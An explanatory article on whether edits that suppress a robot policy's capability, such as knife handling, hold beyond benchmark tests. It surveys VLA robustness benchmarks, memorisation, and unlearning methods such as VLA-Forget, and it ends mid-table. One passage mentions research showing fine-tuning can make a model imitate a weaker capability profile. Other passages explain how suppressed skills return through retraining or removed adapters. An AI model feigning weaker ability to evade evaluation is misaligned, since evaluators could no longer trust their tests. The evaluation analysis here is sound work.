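# Does suppressing a capability on benchmark robot tasks suppress it in the real world?

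## What it means to suppress a robot capability

Capability suppression is any change to a robot's learned control software after which the robot no longer shows some ability in its developers' tests. A manufacturer may want an arm that handles plates and cups but not blades. A laboratory may have to withdraw a skill that its robot learned from recordings the laboratory had no right to use. Many recent robots learn their skills from examples, so programmers can't simply delete a line of code to remove one. Developers instead edit the trained model or add safeguards around it. They then usually run the robot on a few standard tasks and count the failures. The count is good evidence about those tasks, but it is much less clear how far it supports the wider conclusion people tend to want, that the robot can no longer do the thing at all.

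A hypothetical company sells a household robot arm that learned kitchen work from human demonstrations, some of which involved knives. The company edits the arm to stop it from picking up knives, and the arm then fails every knife task on a kitchen benchmark. The company now wants to print "cannot pick up knives" on the box.

### From a camera image to a moving arm

The company edited the arm's policy, the trained function that turns the robot's observations into actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ is the observation at time t and Aₜ is the actions that the policy π yields. The observation combines the camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. The household arm's policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Engineers build a VLA from a network that has learned from web images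 and text to answer questions about pictures, training it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs robot actions.

*ActPrune* (2026), a paper on making VLAs more efficient, describes a typical input: one view from a fixed camera, one from a camera on the robot's wrist, and an instruction such as "Pick a towel and place it in the basket". Software divides each image into a grid of small patches. A vision encoder converts every patch into a list of numbers, and a further small network converts those lists into tokens, the kind of unit in which a language model receives words. Image tokens and word tokens then pass together through a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The last stage turns the result into movement, and *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) describes two ways of doing it. Engineers can split the range of each motion into bins, so that the model picks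 a bin much as it would pick the next word, or they can attach a specialised decoder that generates a smooth path for the joints or the gripper. *ReconVLA* (2025) puts the version with tokens on one line:

A = Q(LLM(E(I), T(S)))

Here E encodes the image I, T breaks the instruction S into tokens, LLM is the language model, and Q translates its output into commands A that the robot can execute. Most recent VLAs for robot arms produce a chunk of several future actions at once, usually target positions for the gripper, and a separate controller carries them out. The cameras then take new images and the cycle repeats. Kadam and Parsa list π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, as taking 73 milliseconds to compute each chunk on one consumer graphics card and issuing up to 50 commands a second.

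No component in this chain is specific to knives. The robot uses the same weights (the network's adjustable numbers) to find and grip a knife as it does a spoon. An edit meant to stop it from handling knives can leave it able to handle some of them, and can also make it worse at handling spoons.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what the cameras show next, so an early mistake can ruin the rest of the rollout. Scoring a policy on recorded data involves no such feedback. Closed-loop tests take place on a physical robot or in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the objects move and draws what the cameras would see. A benchmark task fixes the scene, the instruction and the condition for success so that different laboratories can compare results. RoboCasa, one of the benchmark suites that VLA researchers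 use most, consists of 100 simulated household kitchen tasks.

### Four readings of a failed test

If someone tells the edited arm to pick up the knife and it does not, the result has at least four possible explanations.

- The capability is gone. The weights hold no more that is useful for picking up knives than those of a similar arm that never learned it.
- The capability is there and the test did not bring it out. The arm does nothing on "pick up the knife" and would still lift the same knife if the instruction were to clear the counter.
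- The edit damaged the policy in general. The arm now drops spoons as well.
- The test conditions were wrong. The knife lay out of reach, the simulator gave its handle too little friction, or the scoring program missed a successful lift.

Two simple comparisons help identify failures caused by wrong conditions or general damage. If the unedited arm also fails in the same scene, the failure is not evidence about the edit. If the edited arm fails with spoons and cups that it used to handle, the edit has done more than the company intended. Tests also need to be repeated, because a single failure can be an accident. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which deals with tests in which a program reads the model's answers, treats a single failed item as an observation, not a diagnosis, because ambiguous wording or a misread answer can cause it; a real weakness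 causes consistent failure across similar items. In robot tests, a wet handle or an awkward starting position can also cause a single failure.

Telling a lost capability from a hidden one takes further testing. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes a procedure for language models that take images. The evaluator tests a skill once under normal conditions and once with all the earlier steps correctly supplied. A large improvement means that the model has the skill but fails at an earlier step. A low score even with that help suggests that the skill itself is missing. To test the arm this way, a technician could place the gripper directly over the knife handle and let the policy take over. If the arm then closes its fingers and lifts the knife, the edit has suppressed the approach but left the grasp intact.

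That experiment works because a score is not the same as a capability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that evaluators see only performance on particular tasks and have to infer the capability behind it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", though they leave open whether models are agents in any real sense. Their proposal is a reason to look at how the arm fails as well as how often. Reaching for the knife and fumbling is some evidence that the arm lacks the capability, but staying parked or fetching a spoon is hardly any.

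### Suppression and removal

A suppressed capability may still be fully intact in the model. Removal is a stronger result. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind count a capability as removed if restoring it to the edited model would take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. They call this the gold standard and concede that researchers have not yet met it. In their view, an edit that only makes the capability harder to restore still reduces risk, particularly where users can reach the model only through the developer's own interface.

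For robots, the effort needed to restore a suppressed skill can be measured in demonstrations. Kadam and Parsa note that several projects taught a robot a new task with about 50. If the edited arm relearns to handle knives from five, much of the old skill was probably still in the weights. If it needs about as many as a comparable model whose training never included knives, the company has met DeepMind's standard. Even meeting that standard might offer little protection, because an owner who can record 50 demonstrations and retrain the policy may still get an arm that handles knives.

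Most of what researchers know about the difference between suppressing a capability and removing it comes from language models. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that training on examples of good behaviour, or on human preferences, mainly suppresses capabilities rather than removing them. Unlearning, which edits a trained model to remove the effect of chosen data or a chosen behaviour without full retraining, is more promising, but they cite evidence that it too can leave traces from which the capability later returns. Shah and colleagues also describe it as contested whether any of these methods truly removes knowledge from the weights. VLAs are built on the same kind of network, so they probably have the same problem, but this is an inference, since neither paper tests robots.

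Siddiqui and colleagues also sort controls by whether they act on the training data, the learning, or the system around the policy. A developer can control the data, in this case by deleting the knife demonstrations before training starts. That works only if the developer finds nearly every example that teaches the skill, and a demonstration with a screwdriver may also teach it. A developer can control the learning by changing the weights during or after training. A developer can also control the surrounding system, with a filter that rejects any instruction containing the word "knife" or a separate program that stops the gripper near a blade. Controls of this last kind are designed to suppress a capability and leave it in the policy. Some of them can still give firmer guarantees than an edit to the weights, since a hard stop does not depend on what the network has learned, but they don't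 work against anyone who can switch them off.

If the finished product fails to pick up a knife in a test, the result does not show which of these controls was responsible. Harding and Sharadin address the same problem in chatbots by identifying the model with the core trained function and treating filters and hidden prompts as background conditions of the test. The knife company must similarly decide whether "the arm cannot pick up knives" describes an edited checkpoint, meaning one particular set of weights after the edit, or the whole appliance. If the company tests the appliance with an instruction filter running, it learns very little about the checkpoint, which somebody may later load into a robot that has no filter.

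### How far the claim reaches

Even with the subject settled, claims of suppression differ enormously in scope. For the knife arm they rise roughly like this:

1. The arm fails this task as tested: this steel knife, on this counter, under this sentence.
2. It fails the task with changed objects, scenes and wording, for example with a bread knife in a dim kitchen and the instruction "pass me the blade".
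3. It fails all tasks that need the capability, including those whose instructions never mention a knife, such as loading the dishwasher.
4. The failure carries over to other robot bodies and to complete systems, for example to the same policy with a different gripper, or under a planning program that breaks chores into small steps.
5. All of this remains true after further training, whether by the company, the owner or somebody hostile.

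Each claim in the list includes the ones above it. A counterexample to a narrow claim therefore refutes every broader one, but support for a narrow claim does not by itself support the broader ones. The benchmark result supports the claim about the task as tested. The sentence on the box means at least that the arm fails all tasks that need the capability, and a customer would probably assume this will still be true after next year's software update.

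Extending suppression from one task to all tasks is hard because capabilities share parts. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that even after developers successfully remove knowledge from a large model, the model may rebuild it by combining harmless pieces they left in place. To handle spoons, the arm must be able to find long thin objects on a counter, close its fingers around a handle, lift and carry. If the company wants the arm to keep handling spoons, it has to leave in place most of the skills the arm would need to handle a knife.

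In a complete robot system, the edited policy may not be the only component that can move the arm. Kadam and Parsa mention two general-purpose Gemini models, introduced by Google in October and November 2026, that control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. A product that combined such a model with the edited VLA could pick up a knife without using the VLA.

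### One success against every situation

Showing that a robot still has a capability is easier than showing that the capability has been suppressed. One successful rollout shows that the arm can still pick up a knife, at least in that situation. A cautious tester will repeat the trial a few times in case the gripper hooked the knife by luck, but doesn't need to test other situations. The claim that the arm cannot pick up a knife, however, covers every situation.

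Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations of AI systems in general can establish that a system has a capability but cannot set an upper limit, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their effort to bring the capability out was good enough. This effort, called elicitation, includes better instructions, changed conditions and further training, and the amount of it can drastically change the result. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times by letting models use tools and reason step by step, among other techniques, so the earlier scores were far below the models' limits. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls the point a commonplace. It also cites van der Weij and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning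 can make a model imitate the capability profile of a weaker one, so even a believable pattern of failures does not show that a capability is absent.

A few symbols show where the gap lies. Let X be the set of situations, where a situation fixes the objects, the room, the wording, the robot body and the software around the policy. Let B be the benchmark, a small part of X. For each situation x, let p(x) be the best success rate that elicitation reaches there, and let r be the rate above which people agree to speak of a capability. Then:

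- the arm has the capability if p(x) > r for at least one x in X;
- the arm lacks the capability if p(x) ≤ r for every x in X;
- the benchmark shows, at best, that p(x) ≤ r for every x in B.

Even in a situation it covers, a test measures only the success rate under the instructions and conditions the tester tried, so p(x) may be higher with the best available elicitation. Low p(x) across B also doesn't establish that p(x) is low in the rest of X. If B holds 50 situations and X holds a million, p(x) could be 0 on all 50 and 0.9 on the other 999,950.

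The "best success rate" depends on how much further training is allowed. With unlimited training, p(x) would rise in almost every situation where a knife is within reach, because an arm that can learn to grip spoons can presumably learn to grip knives. A claim that the capability is absent must therefore state how much effort it allows for. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear point at which to stop. Exceeding the effort of a likely attacker would be a conservative rule, but they think it is probably too conservative to be worth the extra work. For the same reason, their standard for removal asks whether the edited arm takes any less effort to teach than an arm that never had the skill, which can be answered even though both can learn it.

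We cannot infer anything about X from low values of p on B without an assumption that links the two. One candidate is similarity, meaning that for every situation in X, B contains one in which the edited arm can pick up a knife at least as easily. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the general problem with a man who claims to recognise forged Ming vases. Testing him on Yuan vases is informative only to the extent that they resemble Ming vases. The assumption is less likely to hold than usual for an edited policy, because the developers may have chosen the examples for their edit from situations like those in B, in which case p is likely to be lowest there.

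Another candidate is that B is a random sample of the situations the arm will meet in use. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's probability of failure as the total probability of the inputs on which it responds wrongly. For the knife arm, the corresponding quantity is the sum of p(x)·Pr(x) over all x in X, where Pr(x) is the probability of meeting situation x. If the sum is small, knife pickups will be rare on average, but the arm could still succeed every time in one particular kitchen, because a single kitchen would barely change the sum. A small sum also gives little protection against a person who deliberately chooses the situation.

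### What the kitchen benchmark leaves out

Suppose that the company's benchmark contains one steel chef's knife on a clear counter, a fixed camera, a few starting positions and the instruction "pick up the knife". Which omissions matter depends on why the company wanted the edit. If it worries about accidents, the ordinary chores in which a knife happens to turn up deserve the most attention. If it worries about malice, the odd wordings and the retraining do. The benchmark leaves out at least the following:

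- other blades, such as a bread knife, a ceramic knife, scissors, a box cutter or a vegetable peeler, and knives that hardly look like knives because a sheath or a tea towel covers them;
- other places for the knife: in a drawer, upright in a block, under water in the sink, stuck in a melon, in the hand of a person who is holding it out;
- instructions that describe the knife without naming it ("the sharp thing next to the bread"), or that come in another language;
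- chores that involve a knife without mentioning one, such as clearing the table, emptying the dishwasher or making a sandwich;
- indirect handling, where the arm lifts a chopping board with the knife on it, grabs a fistful of cutlery, or sweeps the knife off the counter with a sponge;
- rooms other than kitchens, for instance a garage with a workbench or a child's bedroom;
- a different body, such as a second arm, a suction gripper or a humanoid running the same checkpoint;
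- a planning program that never passes on the word "knife" and sends only "close the gripper at this point";
- an owner who records fifty demonstrations of washing up at her own sink, knives included, and trains the arm on them.

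## What success on a robot benchmark measures

To interpret a robot's failure after an edit, a tester has to know what its success before the edit meant. If the household arm used to pick up the benchmark's steel knife in 98 out of 100 rollouts, it may have had a general skill with knives, or it may have learned a single movement that ends where the benchmark always puts the knife. Several research groups have tried to distinguish these possibilities by running unedited policies on a benchmark with altered conditions. Most of this work starts from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, which *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the most widely adopted benchmark for VLAs.

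### How LIBERO trains and tests

VLA researchers mostly use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each, which *Harness VLA* (2026) describes. Spatial tasks differ in how the objects are arranged, Object tasks in which object the arm must pick up, and Goal tasks in the outcome it must produce. The Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, has tasks made up of several subtasks. Each suite provides 500 expert demonstrations, according to *The Better You Learn, The Smarter You Prune* (2025), or about 50 per task. A typical evaluation, such as the one in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), runs every task from 50 fixed starting arrangements. A rollout counts as a failure if the policy does not finish within a set number of time steps, 220 for Spatial tasks and 520 for Long ones, so an edit that only slows the arm can lower the policy's score.

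Zhou and colleagues write a task as T = (l, e, G), where l is the instruction, G the condition for success and e the environment. The environment in turn is e = (W, O, R₀): the look of the surroundings, the objects, and their starting positions. In LIBERO, the test version of each task satisfies

l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G

and only R₀′ differs from R₀, by shifts that Zhou and colleagues describe as too subtle to see. A policy can therefore score well by repeating a movement from its training data with slight corrections. A score of 97% shows that the policy is reliable on forty tasks it has practised, and is much weaker evidence about a forty-first.

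### Changing the scene

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO tasks, changing one of seven factors at a time. The success rates below, in per cent, are for three of the ten: π0, OpenVLA (an open-source VLA), and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that also uses a wrist camera.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard LIBERO) | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
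| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Noise in the camera image | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Layout of objects | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

Some of these changes were large, such as moving the camera to twice its usual distance, and others were as small as turning it by two degrees. None of them changed the arm's task. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected several policies' performance, but moving the target object reduced it greatly. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned the object's usual position more than its identity.

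OpenVLA-OFT was also tested with two factors changed at once. Suppose a policy succeeds in 97% of standard rollouts, and in 60% when either of two factors is changed alone. If the changes acted independently, it would succeed in about 37% of rollouts with both (0.60 × 0.60 / 0.97). OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than independence predicts. This makes it harder to extrapolate from a benchmark to a kitchen, where the light, the camera angle and the clutter all differ together.

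LIBERO-PRO moves objects further and also changes the goal. Zhou and colleagues used it to test OpenVLA, π0 and π0's successor, π0.5. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the target was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5's fell to zero at about 0.4. When the researchers put alphabet soup where the salad dressing normally stood, a policy instructed to pick up the dressing took the soup. When they removed the dressing, the policy closed the gripper on empty space.

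The original LIBERO-PRO scores for new goals need some caution. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found that the released code took the instruction from a file name. The policy therefore received the old instruction while the scoring program checked for the new goal, so even a perfectly obedient policy would have failed. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. Chen, Hou and colleagues corrected it and obtained these success rates for π0.5, in per cent:

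| Suite | Standard | Reworded instruction | Objects trade places | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

The drop therefore remains sharp after the correction, and impossible tasks do not explain it. A hand-written program that knew every object's exact position succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts at the new goals in the Object suite, where π0.5 succeeded in 11%. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, another VLA, succeeded in at most 2.2% of attempts in any suite when the objects' positions were swapped.

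### Whether policies follow the instruction

Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the policies tended to go for the original object anyway. Zhou and colleagues saw nearly the same movement when they gave "xxx" as the instruction. Both groups took this as evidence that the policies largely ignore language.

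Later results suggest that success depends less on understanding the instruction when the scene already identifies the task. The layout of a LIBERO scene usually does so, except in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT on instructions translated from English into nine other languages. Success ranged from 73.2% to 97.8% on the Object suite but never exceeded 15.2% on the Goal suite. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and π0 still succeeded in 43.4% of Object rollouts but only 2.2% of Goal rollouts.

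Chen, Hou and colleagues looked at what π0.5 does when it fails. A person watched 381 rollouts with changed instructions or scenes and labelled the behaviour in each. In 52% the arm did the original task, and in another 15% it did some other task from its training data. In 27% it did roughly what the new situation required, and in only 4% did it make no coherent movement. A second person labelled 117 of the rollouts and agreed with the first in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar.

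Their explanation is that the policy uses the instruction as a key for looking up a movement. In an idealised form,

π(a | s, l) = π(a | k(l)), with k(l) = argminⱼ d(f(l), f(lⱼ))

where a is the action, s the scene, f turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and d measures the distance between two such lists. The policy finds the training instruction lⱼ closest to the one it has received and performs the movement that went with it. The real policy also uses its cameras along the way. When the researchers moved a target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts. But when they put a different object in the target's usual place and then shifted that object by 10 centimetres, the arm tracked and picked up the wrong object in all nine attempts.

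So if someone tells the household arm to "pick up the spoon" and a knife is lying where the spoon usually lies, the arm may well pick up the knife. A filter on the word "knife" would not prevent this, and an edit that changed only how the policy responds to that word might not either.

### What a policy can lose without losing points

A VLA's language model is a stack of similar layers called blocks. In their 2026 GateProbe paper, Sun, Feng and colleagues removed half of the language blocks from OpenVLA-OFT, and its success rate on LIBERO rose from 95.0% to 98.3%. The removed blocks may have been redundant for every robot task, or they may have done something that LIBERO does not require, such as making sense of an unfamiliar sentence. LIBERO results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the benchmark uses the same instructions for testing and training. OpenVLA-OFT can also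 do without most of its image tokens, losing only 1.25 points when *APS-VLA* (2026) discarded 75% of them.

A suppression claim also implies that the edit left other skills intact. If OpenVLA-OFT can lose half its language blocks and score higher, an unchanged score on the other LIBERO tasks is weak evidence of that. Varying the test conditions can expose more of the damage. *SPAR* (2026) shrank π0.5, trained the smaller version further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and tested it on LIBERO-Plus. Under changed lighting, one shrunken version scored 93.8%, against 95.8% for the full policy. The gap was larger with a changed starting pose (52.0 against 74.8%) and with reworded instructions (64.9 against 85.8%).

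### Harder benchmarks and physical robots

Newer benchmarks cover a wider range of difficulty. RoboLab, for example, sorts 120 tasks along three axes of competence and into three levels of difficulty. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks, and ten of them on 18 tasks with physical two-armed robots. The simulated tasks cover precise movement, memory, long sequences, changed scenes, and new requests that call for familiar skills. The best policy succeeded in 8.8% of simulated attempts. A month later, in August 2026, the highest success rate had risen to 14.9%, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). On the physical robots, π0.5 had the highest success rate, at 12.8%. Expert human operators controlling the same arms remotely succeeded in 76% of simulated attempts and in every physical one.

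RoboDojo also tests policies in changed scenes. In 12 of the simulated tasks, half of the rollouts use the standard scene and the other half vary the background, lighting, clutter and objects. π0.5 fell from 20.9 in the standard scenes to 5.8 in the varied ones, on a 100-point scale that gives credit for partial progress. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which had the best score in the standard scenes, fell from 22.0 to 1.6.

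In the same data, the ten policies' average scores in simulation and on physical robots have a rank correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. π0.5 leads both rankings, but InternVLA-A1 rises from eighth in simulation to second on the physical robots, and StarVLA-α falls from fourth to eighth. Ten policies are too few for a precise estimate. RoboDojo's simulated and physical tasks also do not match one to one, so a faithful simulation of a particular task might better predict scores on its physical counterpart.

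Physical scores are noisy as well. *RoboDojo* repeated its whole physical evaluation three times for three policies. The standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points, but on a single task, with ten attempts per round, it reached 15.3 points. Claims of suppression often concern only one or a few tasks, where this noise is greatest.

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real success across policies would not show that an edit's effect carries over from simulation to reality. An edit could disrupt a policy's response to a simulator's artificial images but not to real camera images. The memorisation seen in simulation does also occur on physical arms. Chen, Hou and colleagues trained π0.5 on 400 demonstrations with a real robot arm, all in one layout. It succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts in familiar conditions, but in only 3 of 40 when the objects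 were in new positions.

### When the edit breaks a memorised movement

If the household arm passed its knife test with a memorised movement, an edit that breaks the link between "pick up the knife" and that movement would reduce the score to zero. The arm might still be able to steer towards a handle, close its fingers around it and lift.

Chen, Hou and colleagues produced a zero of this kind by replacing the internal state that guides π0.5's actions, throughout each rollout, with one computed from a different task. The policy completed its original task in all 200 control rollouts. With the replacement, it completed the task in none of 200 rollouts, and in 109 of them the arm ended up nearer to the other task's object. The method was crude because it also cut the arm off from its current view of the scene. But a benchmark would have recorded complete suppression, even though the policy's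 weights were unchanged and still held the capability.

The rollouts suggest that π0.5 falls somewhere between memorising movements and having a general skill. It often chose its target by habit, but it followed that target when the target moved, so some of its control of the arm adapts to what it sees. A new instruction or a few new demonstrations could put that adaptable part back to use after an edit. If the policy had only memorised a movement, it would have no general skill for an edit to leave behind, and breaking the movement would remove nearly everything.

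### When the policy was fragile to begin with

Changing only the arm's starting pose lowered π0's success rate from 94.2% to 6.6%. A policy this sensitive to its inputs may be just as sensitive to small changes in its weights, although the studies of changed scenes did not test that. If so, failing a knife task after a weight edit would show only that the edit had pushed the policy outside the narrow conditions in which it worked, and almost any edit of similar size might have done the same.

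Checking whether the arm can still handle spoons helps distinguish a precise edit from general damage, but only if the spoon task is about as fragile as the knife task. Fragility varies a lot between tasks. For example, when objects trade places, π0.5 keeps nearly half of its success on the Spatial suite but about a tenth on the Long suite. If the knife task were a long sequence and the spoon task a single short grasp, general damage could make the arm fail with knives but still succeed with spoons, just as a precise edit would.

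A drop in a benchmark score can also have a cause outside the model's weights. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenVLA's published score of 84.7% on the Spatial suite. The policy scored 30.0%, though there was no error message and its movements looked plausible. The researchers traced the problem to a modified software library that reported the same version number as the ordinary one. OpenVLA-OFT works correctly with the modified library, so nobody had noticed the problem. If the library changed in this way between the tests before and after an edit to the model, the drop in score would look like a large and convincing suppression effect.

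### When the policy could not do the task

If the unedited policy already fails a task, its score has almost no room to fall, which statisticians call a floor effect. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on LIBERO but succeeded in only 0.02% of attempts on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, so any edit meant to suppress a capability would appear to work perfectly there. Difficulty can also vary widely within one benchmark. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT reached 96.7% in one of the 22 test settings, while none of seven policies exceeded 6.7% in two others.

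A low but nonzero success rate can also mislead. On RoboDojo's tasks with new requests, the best policy succeeded in 1.67% of attempts. If each attempt has that chance of success, the probability of 50 straight failures is (1 − 0.0167)⁵⁰, or about 43%. So if the unedited policy succeeds once in 50 attempts and the edited policy fails all 50 of its attempts, the difference is almost no evidence that the edit suppressed the capability.

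The fragility of robot policies makes this problem worse. To show that suppression holds beyond the benchmark, the tester has to change the objects, the room and the wording, and those same changes make unedited policies fail. Unedited policies score high enough on standard LIBERO for a large drop to show, but only in a narrow set of conditions. RoboDojo tests far broader conditions, but policies rarely succeed in them, so an edit has little success to remove.

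### Whether better training and testing solve this

Defenders of benchmark evidence can reply that memorised movements and fragility should be less of a worry with newer policies and benchmarks. The policies learn from more varied data, much of it from physical robots, and the benchmarks vary the scene during the test.

Results on LIBERO-Plus largely support the claim of fragility. Across the whole benchmark, OpenVLA scored 15.6% and π0 scored 53.6%. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a newer design that scores 98.2% on standard LIBERO. Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes, which raised its total score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera viewpoints, but only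 from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose.

There has been much less progress on reducing memorisation. π0.5 scores 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus but averages 27% across the four suites when LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a difference between the benchmarks that probably explains much of the gap. LIBERO-Plus shifts the target and adds distracting objects, so a familiar movement can still succeed with some correction. After a swap in LIBERO-PRO, the familiar movement leads to the wrong object. A policy can therefore become much more robust while still relying on memorised movements.

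Suitably varied training data can reduce that reliance. Chen, Hou and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction called for a different movement because the scene was different, for instance a mirror image of the original. They then trained the policy on each original demonstration together with its counterpart. When objects traded places, average success rose from 36% to 59%. On the real arm, they kept the total at 400 demonstrations but spread them over four layouts, and success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40. The extra training did not help with distinctions missing from the new data. Every instruction in the Spatial suite involves picking up a bowl, and the policy still picked up the bowl when the instruction named something else.

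Harder benchmarks do not solve the floor effect. π0.5 was the best policy on RoboDojo's physical robots, and it still failed in about seven of every eight attempts. For now, the most informative test of an edit is probably to run a policy like π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, which unlearning researchers have already begun to use. It succeeds there often enough for a real drop to show, under conditions that differ from those of its training. If an edited arm failed to pick up knives throughout such a test, that would be good evidence that the suppression holds in a dim kitchen or with a moved camera, but much weaker evidence that it holds when a knife is lying where the spoon used to be.

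## Tests on recorded demonstrations

The easiest way to check an edit is to test the policy on recordings of people operating the arm, which requires no robot or simulator. The developer gives the edited policy the camera images and instruction from each recorded moment and compares its output with the action the person took. The developer does this for a forget set, which contains the behaviour to suppress (here, the knife demonstrations), and a retain set, which contains behaviour to preserve, such as handling spoons and cups. After a successful edit, the policy predicts the recorded actions badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) took about three minutes to score a small policy on recordings and under an hour to score π0.5. By comparison, each attempt on a physical arm takes minutes of a person's attention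 and a manual reset.

### How VLA-Forget edits a policy

The same prediction errors can also guide the edit. In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) edited OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens. Most of their recordings came from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations that OpenVLA had been trained on. The behaviour to suppress might be an unsafe action, the handling of a sensitive object, or a mistaken link between words and movement, such as grasping the red cup when told to pick up the blue one.

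VLA-Forget uses a boundary set D_m alongside the forget set D_f and the retain set D_r. For each forget example, the method searches the recordings outside D_f for close neighbours, which have similar images or a similar instruction. For the knife arm, a neighbour might show a spatula lying where the knife usually lies. The boundary set is meant to stop the edit from spreading to such cases.

Let x be an image with its instruction, y the recorded action tokens, p the probabilities that the edited policy gives to possible actions, and p₀ those of the original policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. VLA-Forget combines four losses:

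- The retain loss is the average of −log p(y | x) + β·KL(p₀ ‖ p) over D_r. It is low when the policy still predicts the recorded actions and still resembles the original.
- The forget loss is the average of −log p(y | x) over D_f. It is high when the policy gives little probability to the unwanted actions.
- The mismatch loss is the average of KL(p ‖ p₀) over D_f. It is high when the policy's whole response to a forget example has moved away from the original response.
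- The feature loss is the squared distance between the edited and original policies' internal representations of the images in D_r and D_m.

The edit then minimises

L_retain + λ_feat·L_feat − λ_f·L_forget − λ_m·L_mismatch

where the λs set the weight of each goal. The minus signs mean that training pushes the forget and mismatch losses up. Neither of those two losses specifies what the arm should do instead.

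VLA-Forget changes only some layers. For each layer l of the vision encoder and the projector (the small network that turns the encoder's output into tokens), it computes

φ(l) = ‖g_f‖ / (‖θ_l‖ + ε) · (1 − cos(g_f, g_r))^α

where θ_l are the layer's weights, g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to them, and ε only prevents division by zero. The score is high if small changes to the layer strongly affect the forget loss and the two gradients point in different directions. For the upper layers of the language model, which produce the action tokens, the score is simply ‖g_f‖ / (‖g_r‖ + ε).

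The method then trains the policy in three stages. It first trains the vision encoder, to weaken the policy's response to images of the target. It then trains the projector, to break the link between those images and the words of the instruction, and finally the selected language layers, to suppress any remaining tendency to act. If the policy has still not forgotten enough, the method adds another language layer. Where the gradients of two losses conflict, it removes the conflicting part before updating the weights.

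VLA-Forget trains small add-on matrices called adapters and leaves the original weights frozen. The developer, or anyone else who receives the adapters as separate files, can therefore remove them and fully restore the original policy, including its knife skills. Merging the adapters into the weights prevents this kind of removal.

### The four methods it competes with

Ranjan and Polyzou applied four existing unlearning methods to the same starting checkpoint with the same training budget:

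- Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It changes the weights so as to raise the forget loss. Since −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, the method has no natural stopping point.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes in the same direction but eases off. It multiplies each gradient ascent step by 2pᵇ / (pᵇ + p₀ᵇ), where b is a setting and p and p₀ are the edited and original probabilities of the recorded action. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the policy abandons that action.
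- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the forget data and to the other data, and shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget data.
- SalUn finds the weights to which the forget loss is most sensitive and updates only those.

The results below are for OpenVLA with Open X-Embodiment data. An accuracy drop is the fall in the share of recorded action tokens that the policy predicts correctly, so a drop of 0.88 means that share fell by 88 percentage points.

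| Method | Forget accuracy drop | Retain accuracy drop | Task success (%) | Safety violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.70 | 0.28 | 68 | 17 |
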